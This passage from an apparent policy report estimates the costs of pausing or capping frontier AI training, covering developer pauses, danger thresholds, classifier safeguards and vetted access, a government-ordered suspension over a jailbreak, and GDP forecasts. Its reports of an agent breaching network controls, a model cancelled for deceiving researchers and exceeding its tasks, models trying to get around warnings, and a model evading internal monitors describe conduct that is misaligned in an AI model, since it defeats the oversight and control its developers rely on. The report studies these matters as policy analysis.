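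Anthropic's pause also applied to models it had not yet released. The company's wider security drive may have affected customers more than the pause did. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. A training cap would not require reassigning engineers in this way, but safety work can slow product development by taking engineers away from it.

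The September pause was broader. An OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network controls and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped the affected training run, then stopped all other training of its most capable models, all evaluation of them, and any inference in which they used tools. It decided never to resume training the model involved.

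The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had ended that pause and restarted training on October 1, after repairing weaknesses that its own agents found during tests. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming reinforcement learning and "internal inference", which suggests that customers kept their access during the pause. Within the company, however, stopping training was not enough to make the models safe, and OpenAI also had to stop some of their use.

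### From weeks to years

These pauses show that a developer can interrupt training for a few weeks and keep its products on sale, but they are poor evidence about a cap lasting years. OpenAI could draw on models it had nearly finished, and it kept its staff and chips for work it expected to resume. Other companies kept training, so customers who wanted a better model could still hope to buy one elsewhere. An international cap would remove that alternative, and the stock of nearly finished models would run out.

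The effect of delaying training also compounds over time, which a short pause doesn't show. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a developer's computing power grows by about 5% in two weeks, so a two-week delay leaves a training run only slightly smaller than it could otherwise have been. Over three years, computing power grows 64-fold. Nobody knows how much more useful a model trained with 64 times the compute would be, and a two-week pause provides no evidence about it.

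OpenAI's pauses were short, but the company reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work, without quantifying either. It also expects to pause again as new problems appear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). A series of such pauses could slow development noticeably, even if each lasted only days.

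Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that pacing should mean developers take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed time (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The length of a pause then depends on how hard the problem is. OpenAI could close a gap in its network within days, while Scher and colleagues want training to wait until researchers can reliably make a superintelligent system do what people intend, which they think could take decades.

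## Are the most dangerous AI capabilities also the most profitable?

A capability threshold costs an AI developer little if its customers have no use for the restricted skill. Accountants don't need a model's help with nerve agents, but programmers may lose a good deal when a model refuses to look for security flaws, because finding flaws is part of their job. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published threshold definitions detailed enough to compare with what people pay for.

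### The danger levels that developers have set

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, if tests can measure it, and if the tools of 2021 could not have done the same. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

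Each area has two levels. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, so the safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

Anthropic sets its levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy and in a separate compliance framework for laws such as the EU AI Act. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, explains how the company tests for those levels. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments, lists four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. Neither company's main list includes persuasion,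 though Anthropic tests for it.

The developers see more than marginal commercial value in these areas. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* follows its list of tracked capabilities with a remark about AI's "most transformative benefits".

### What customers use AI for

Programming is a large business for Anthropic. In February 2026 the company announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, with more than $2.5 billion of that, or about 18%, coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. That share may have changed since, and it excludes revenue from other companies that build programming tools on Claude and pay for access through its application programming interface (API). The January 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts samples of Claude use by occupational task, found that computing and mathematical work made up about a third of conversations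 on Claude's website and nearly half of API traffic.

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified messages from a large sample of consumer conversations and found that only 4.2% concerned computer programming. Most of the rest asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing.

These figures are compatible because they count different things. The ChatGPT study covered consumer accounts and left out business plans and the API, where much of the coding takes place. Message counts are also a poor guide to revenue, because someone who asks for a recipe on a free account pays nothing, while an employer may pay for a programming agent to work for hours. Still, the small share of coding messages shows that most people who use a chatbot have little direct use for the skill that worries cybersecurity experts.

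### Software and cyber attack

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

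Much of this work is ordinary software maintenance. A programmer has to find a security flaw before repairing it, and often writes a small program that triggers the flaw to confirm that it is real. An attacker takes the same steps, except for the repair. Anthropic sells this skill in Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs.

Coding and hacking skills have also risen together. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reported significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity in Astra, then an upcoming model, and OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level of cyber capability. A joint rise in one model does not prove that better coding caused better hacking, since OpenAI may have trained for both.

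Anthropic's filters have trouble separating dangerous uses of AI from profitable ones. In an outside test of Fable 5.1, they diverted roughly half of the coding runs to an older model, compared with under 10% of runs that involved other tools or operating a computer. The test scenarios contained planted attacks, so the filters probably divert a much smaller share of everyday programming. But Anthropic acknowledges that they still block some harmless work.

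Claude Opus 5 is the best evidence that the most dangerous capabilities and the most profitable ones don't completely overlap. It scores 160.73 on Anthropic's index of general capability, almost the same as Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, and is slightly better at diagnosing faults in Anthropic's own software. Yet Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms it on almost all of Anthropic's reported cyber tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*) attributes Opus 5's weakness at cyberattacks partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid the relevant training. He adds that Anthropic presents the model as equal to Fable 5 on many practical tasks at half the price. A company can therefore buy nearly the best coding ability without also getting the best cyberattack ability.

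A model can do damage without having the best attacking ability. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes notable misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, fraud and influence campaigns. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, the people involved used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which Anthropic sells widely. Its more powerful Fable and Mythos models became available only partway through that period, so their absence is not strong evidence that they are harder to misuse.

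### Automated AI research

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Any software company would pay for that kind of help. The Critical level is a superhuman research scientist, or progress from one generation of models to the next in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

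Anthropic's threshold can also be met in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or automation could dramatically speed up AI progress. For the second, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling. Anthropic (2026) specified in an April update to its policy that the overall pace of improvement in AI capabilities must double, not just the productivity of its researchers.

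Much AI research consists of writing, running and repairing code, so a model sold for programming is also useful for AI research. For example, one of Anthropic's tests, CoBench, gives a model the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and the model has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Customers pay for this kind of debugging, and Anthropic also counts the result as evidence on whether AI can replace its research staff. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace them would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scores below that.

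METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Mythos 5.1 before its release. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a contest to train a small language model efficiently, though METR thinks it may have been trained on similar tasks. It remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concludes that such models are strongest where success is easy to measure and feedback is plentiful. That describes many commercial programming tasks, but not deciding which experiments are worth running. So far, the commercially useful skills have developed faster than those needed to automate research completely.

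A developer can therefore gain a lot from using AI in its own laboratory without reaching the threshold. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that the model sped up overall progress less than twofold, and METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high.

The gap between productivity and progress is easy to explain. Suppose half the time needed for an advance goes into staff work and half into waiting for chips to finish experiments. If the staff become four times as fast, the total time falls from 1 to

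0.5 / 4 + 0.5 = 0.625,

so progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.6. The company would save a great deal of labour and remain below its own danger level.

That is not very reassuring if nobody can measure the level reliably. Anthropic says its indicators lag behind events, and it has withheld many of them from the public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's August report rated the risk low, with less confidence than before.

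### Biology

In biology, the overlap between dangerous and profitable capabilities depends on the danger level. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's lower level, CB-1, both cover helping people with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate science degree. A drug company has little use for this help, because its scientists already know the laboratory methods and do not want a weapon. The lawful market for work on the most dangerous pathogens consists mainly of vaccine developers, public health laboratories and defence researchers.

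Even science as a whole is a modest part of AI use. The September 2025 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index put the life, physical and social sciences together at about 7% of Claude conversations, and work on dangerous pathogens can account for only a small part of that. But conversation counts may understate the commercial value of biology, since one successful drug can earn billions.

The upper levels are much closer to what a biotechnology company would buy. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can fully engineer a biological threat without human intervention. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 if it can do the work of one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A company developing a new medicine faces the same shortage of specialists.

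Several of Anthropic's tests for CB-2 are useful tasks in their own right, which makes the connection between dangerous and profitable capabilities plain. For one test, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, and the model has to predict and design the behaviour of RNA sequences. The comparison group was 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. In another test, the model has to judge whether altered shells of AAV, a virus that gene therapies use for delivery, will still package their contents.

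In a third exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models and had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were plant disease experts and three were general microbiologists. The experts' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Such help could benefit farmers, but the result also suggests that a weapons programme might need fewer specialists.

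Anthropic nevertheless judges that Mythos 5.1 has not reached CB-2. The model rarely has original ideas, tends to accept a poor plan until someone challenges it, and makes mistakes that only an expert would notice. The biology experts who tried to use it for weapons development gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness. These weaknesses also limit its value in drug research, so a developer that fixes them for commercial customers will bring the model closer to CB-2.

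### Persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy, but dropped it in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It still forbids customers from using its products for political manipulation. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its duties under the EU AI Act, and notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

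Anthropic defines two tiers of capability for harmful manipulation. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over time without their noticing.

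To test for this, Anthropic uses a version of the model without its usual training against harmful requests. The model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, where it opens accounts, posts messages, tracks the response and copes with bans. One campaign tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and another tries to deepen social divisions. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range for Tier 2. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, scored 18.5 and 22.0. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the scores are close to the maximum and the targets were other copies of Claude, which may be easier or harder to persuade than people.

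Apart from the deception, these are the tasks of a marketing department. It is hard to determine how much companies pay AI developers for them. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that writing made up about 40% of work-related messages in mid-2025, but about two thirds of writing requests asked the model to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied. Heavy use for writing is therefore weak evidence of demand for persuasion. An honest advertiser also doesn't need the invented people or hidden changes of belief that set Tier 2 apart.

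### How the four domains compare

| Domain | Upper danger level | Commercial use of the skill | Main evidence for overlap | Main evidence against | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and cyber attack | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many critical systems without help (OpenAI) | Programming, security testing, repairs | Coding earns billions of dollars, and Astra improved in both skills together | Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5.1 in general ability but weaker in attack | Strong for finding flaws, weaker for exploiting them |
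| Automated AI research | Replaces research staff or doubles the pace of progress (Anthropic) | Programming, and the developer's own research | The same debugging work serves customers and laboratories | Models still lack research judgement | Strong |
| Biology | Replaces scarce specialists in developing new weapons (Anthropic) | Drug research, gene therapy, crop protection | Tests for CB-2 use commercially valuable tasks | Few lawful customers need help with known weapons | Weak at the lower level, stronger at the upper |
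| Persuasion | Runs deceptive campaigns almost alone (Anthropic) | Advertising, sales, fundraising | Campaigns use ordinary marketing skills | Most writing requests concern the user's own text | Unclear |

The overlap between dangerous and profitable capabilities is best documented for software, where both revenue and test results are available. For AI research, the overlap follows from the nature of the work, but the benefit is hard to price because the developer uses much of it internally. In biology, a threshold at CB-1 would probably cost little revenue, but one at CB-2 could restrict some of the most valuable scientific uses of AI, including uses that hardly exist yet.

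### One general factor behind most test scores

Dangerous and profitable capabilities may improve together even where the tasks look different, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. A developer that improves a model for lawyers may also improve it for virologists. Researchers measure this tendency with the general factor, a single number per model that accounts for as much as possible of the differences in scores.

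In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared dozens of openly available models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and code, and found that one factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. Ren and colleagues applied a similar method to safety tests in *Safetywashing* (2024) and found that scores on a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity rose strongly with general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) also found a dominant general factor, along with a second pattern in which some models were good at acting as agents but comparatively weak at mathematics and vision.

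Anthropic's index of general capability builds on this idea. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In its usual form, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d))),

where c is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because each model has only one c, the formula assumes that programming, biology and law all draw on the same ability. It does not prove it.

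Readers can judge how well a single number describes a model by how much it changes when the tests change. Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests. For Mythos 5.1, the 95% range runs from 158.20 to 169.00. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are only 2.5 points apart, so their order depends on which tests Anthropic includes.

Among models this close, general ability does little to predict a particular danger. Opus 5 scores slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the general index but lower on a virology test (0.55 against 0.59), though it was ahead on an older version of that test. Across these three models, the general index has a correlation of about −0.2 with the virology score and about 0.8 with results on the voter suppression campaign, but three models are far too few for either figure to mean much. A regulator deciding between two frontier models cannot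 rely on the strong correlations in the older studies, which come from comparing weak models with much stronger ones.

A developer may be able to separate two skills even if they are strongly correlated. Suppose models' scores in programming and virology each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability and are otherwise unrelated. Across all models, the two scores then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Among models with the same general ability, the correlation is zero, and a developer could choose one that is good at programming and poor at virology.

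The correlations also reflect how developers have trained their models so far. Most have used a broad mixture of web pages, code and scientific text, so their models learned many skills at once. Comparing those models cannot show what would happen if a developer left out virology or stopped rewarding successful attacks. To find out, researchers have to remove the dangerous skill from a model and measure how much other ability it loses.

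## Can a dangerous capability be withheld while the profitable one is sold?

A developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, block those requests with a separate filter, or reserve the full model for customers it has vetted. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used refusals, filters and vetting to sell models they considered too dangerous to release without limits.

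### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a model can lack dangerous knowledge but keep its other abilities. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed text about biological threats from some models' training data. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to select which of those to remove. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy test for knowledge of biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

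The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in as many as 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within a few dozen such steps. But the filtered models could use dangerous information when it was supplied with the request, as a search tool would do.

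These models were far smaller than frontier models, which might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering is also better at removing facts than skills. Removing text about security flaws, for example, would probably make a model worse at programming. The result covers only abilities unrelated to the filtered material, whereas a vaccine company would pay for closely related ones. To give that company an unfiltered version, the AI developer would have to train a second model.

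### Refusals and classifiers

Training a model to refuse doesn't remove the skill, and users can sometimes reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore add classifiers that check requests and answers while the model is running. When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's Fable models, a less capable Opus model normally answers instead.

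Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, so the developer has to choose which mistake it would rather make more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. A wider margin stops more attackers but also annoys more customers. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin in cybersecurity than it gave any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards still triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

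Safeguards that withhold a dangerous capability affect some users far more than others. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms or laboratory results. An update in August cut the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic says harmless and harmful work can look alike in this field. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

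Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until the classifier was more precise, but it estimates that this would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Instead, it released the model with the less precise classifier, which mostly affected biologists. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust.

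A developer can preserve much of a product's value by having a less capable model answer blocked requests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge. When Opus 4.8 answered those questions instead, the two models together scored 53%, the highest result recorded until then. Fable 5's ranking dropped significantly in tests that counted refusals as failures.

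### Full access for vetted customers

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical parameters. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to everyone and gives vetted individuals and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Life scientists could apply at launch, and an equivalent programme for cybersecurity was to follow. For the current version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same starting price as for Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. By default, however, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

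A developer can also sell the results of a restricted skill without giving customers control of it. Any company with an Enterprise subscription can have Mythos scan its code through Claude Security, even without Anthropic's approval for direct access. The customer sees the findings but cannot aim the model at someone else's system as freely as a vetted user could.

OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. On September 1 it announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it released Astra to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and outside developers access within days. Only a small group of testers initially received the advanced cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical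 infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the others.

To release Astra this way, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI warns that these checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks not obviously related to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface stops. A false alarm may therefore be more disruptive for a business that has built Astra into its own product than for someone using the chat window.

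### Why Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed the order.

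According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. This is Anthropic's side of the dispute, and the company says the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

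Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It has since proposed that developers and governments judge a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover.

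The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The US Commerce Secretary confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on July 1, but the new classifier wrongly flagged more requests during ordinary programming.

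Neither of Anthropic's statements gives a figure for lost revenue. A company with no sales for 18 days would lose about 5% of a year's revenue. Anthropic's direct loss was probably much smaller, because its other models stayed on sale and customers had had only three days to start relying on Fable 5. The same order a year after launch could have disrupted far more businesses.

### Why OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Sol but not GPT-6.1 Astra

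*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release after internal tests. The model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

An agent's tendency to exceed its instructions is harder to separate from the product than a skill in virology. A classifier can recognise a question about viruses and send it to a less capable model. But an agent may exceed its instructions while booking a trip or repairing a database, so blocking particular subjects doesn't help. OpenAI's monitors can stop individual actions, but the company regards them as a second layer of defence and wants future models to behave well enough never to trigger them.

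Soon afterwards OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that it matches GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, on the programming test DeepSWE at about a fifth of the cost. On a test of operating a computer, it comes within 2.1 percentage points of GPT-6 Astra. Customers therefore went without whatever GPT-6.1 Astra would have added, particularly on long tasks without human help, but those who had found GPT-6 Astra too expensive gained a good substitute.

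OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Sol even though the model tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of cases in one test. The rate was 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 17.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

The episode shows that a developer can withhold one model with only modest loss to its customers while it has others to sell. It does not show that a halt to training would cause as little loss, because GPT-6.1 Sol was itself a new model.

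### Comparing the cost of safeguards and a halt

A threshold that triggers safeguards lets the developer sell the new model with some tasks blocked, while one that triggers a halt leaves every customer with the old model. Suppose the new model is worth G more to its customers than the old one. A halt loses all of G. If safeguards send a share s of the work to the old model, the loss is roughly

s × G,

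plus the cost of building and running the safeguards. With s at 5%, the figure Anthropic gave for sessions in June, the first part of that loss is a twentieth of what a halt would cost. The true share could be higher, because one blocked session in drug research may be worth more than many ordinary ones.

On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Anthropic reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 52.6% for the earlier Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2's extra safeguards therefore lowered its score by 0.7 points, while keeping the new model off the market would have left users with a score 22 points lower. The safeguards have a much larger effect in cybersecurity, which they target. At the June launch, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers sent those tasks to Opus 4.8, so a security firm without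 special access gained almost nothing on them from the new model.

Safeguards are cheaper than a halt only if they keep the dangerous skill from people who would misuse it. Astra went on general sale within days of reaching OpenAI's highest danger level. A rule that halted models at that level would have prevented the sale. But if someone finds a broad jailbreak or steals the parameters, a rule that relies on safeguards may allow the harm that a halt would have avoided. The advantage of safeguards also depends on how the rule defines failure. Under the Fable 5 order, one disputed bypass led to a worldwide suspension. A developer that expected such suspensions often would have to treat safeguards as little better than a halt.

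### Open-weight models

A developer can apply different safeguards to different customers only if it runs the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifier and train away the refusals. When OpenAI delayed its own open-weight model for more safety tests, Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back," according to Samaa TV.

A rule requiring vetted access above a certain danger level would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model above that level, though companies could still sell similar models as a service. Filtering the training data might keep a published model below that level, since *Deep Ignorance* found that the protection survived extensive retraining. But filtering would have to work for much larger models, and users could still supply the missing information.

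### Security and biology researchers

Blocking most affects people whose lawful work resembles an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models had refused many cyber defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for vetted users. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's system with permission. It also blocks most biology research.

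Vetting can restore access, but only for those who apply and qualify. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries in one expansion of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. By comparison, it described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A threshold that triggers safeguards can therefore have a small total cost and still keep the best tools from a small security firm or a university laboratory.

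### Danger before the first sale

Restricting customers does little to stop a model from causing harm inside the company that built it. OpenAI says a model with Astra's cyber skills could do damage without any malicious user, during development as well as after release. The company now evaluates such models before its own staff can use them, and it can block that use. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never tried. However, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage.

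Controls on sales can do little to limit automated AI research. Anthropic blocks Fable users from a narrow set of tasks in frontier AI development, such as building systems for training across many chips. At first it limited the model's help without telling users, but an outcry described by the software developer Simon Willison led the company to make the blocks visible. These blocks do not stop Anthropic from using its own models to build better ones.

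Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. The estimate concerned an unreleased model. The 1.9 figure is close to the doubling of progress that Anthropic treats as a danger threshold, and Mowshowitz argues that the company cannot confidently claim to be below it. A rule to reduce this danger would have to restrict the developer's own use of the model or stop its training, and either could delay the products customers were waiting for.

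## How much growth would be lost?

A limit on frontier training can reduce only the growth that would have come from models nobody has trained yet. The loss therefore depends on how much AI would add to growth without the limit, and on training dependence, the share of that addition that requires new frontier runs. Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add, and there is even less evidence on how much of it existing models could deliver.

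### A worked example

Suppose an economy grows 2% a year without AI, and AI adds 1 percentage point. If half of AI's contribution requires new frontier runs, a cap lowers growth from 3% to 2.5%. After five years, GDP as a fraction of what it would have been is

(1.025 / 1.03)^5 = 0.976,

so the economy is about 2.4% smaller than it would have been without the cap. It has still grown, by 13% instead of 16%. With a training dependence of 10% the loss would be 0.5%, and with 90% it would be 4.3%.

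Training dependence probably won't stay constant. At first, businesses can still find new uses for the models they have, and better models matter more as those uses run out. If dependence rises in equal steps from zero in the first year to 100% in the fifth, GDP is again about 2.4% lower after five years, but only 0.2% lower after two. From the fifth year on, the gap grows by about a percentage point a year. A government that reviewed the cap after two years could easily conclude that it had almost no effect on GDP.

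### How much AI might add

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on GDP. Acemoglu calculates the effect from the share of tasks AI affects and the average cost it saves on them. For example, if AI affected 5% of the economy's work by value and cut the cost of that work by a quarter, GDP would rise by about 1.25%. He estimates a rise of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* Even if all of that growth required new frontier training runs, a ten-year cap on them would leave GDP at most 1.6% lower at the end of the decade.

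Acemoglu's estimate should also depend little on further frontier training, because he relies on existing studies of how much AI helps with particular tasks. This reliance is a weakness if later models can do work that earlier ones could not. He first circulated the paper in May 2024, so those studies predate the programming agents that companies now buy.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the largest technology companies' spending on data centres breaks even only if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold. They treat that rise as a boom that has already happened, and assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. AI then raises GDP by 5.4% by 2030 if no further boom occurs, 19.7% if one does and 58.2% if both do. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty,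 so the probabilities of these outcomes are not a forecast based on evidence.

With no further boom, AI adds about 0.8 percentage points a year, close to the 1 point in the worked example. Wachter and Wachter project US GDP at about $31.5 trillion in 2026, so a 2.4% loss would be about $760 billion a year.

Their scenarios also show how much a cap could reduce GDP. If the first boom came from existing models and any later boom needs new frontier runs, a cap would hold AI's contribution at 5.4%. The probability-weighted average across the three outcomes is about 26%, so GDP in 2030 would be about 16% lower than expected without the cap. The loss would be much smaller if a later boom could come from companies reorganising their work around existing models.

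Investment reflects managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter allow for a bubble like the one in fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They also note that rivals may overinvest because each hopes to win most of the market. If companies are building data centres partly for models they haven't trained yet, even some of the first boom depends on new training.

Models in which AI can replace human workers give much higher estimates. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe an Epoch AI model in which growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. When they add cautious investors, workers who can't change jobs and developers who capture only part of the value they create, growth still reaches 12% a year at 40% automation. They call the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 far too aggressive to be plausible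 and trust the model only for broad conclusions.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares such forecasts. In its low scenario, based on Acemoglu, AI raises annual growth by 0.12 percentage points from a historical rate of 2.07%. At the high end, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. AI would then add more than 200 times as much to annual growth as in the low scenario.

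### Tools and agents in RAND's model

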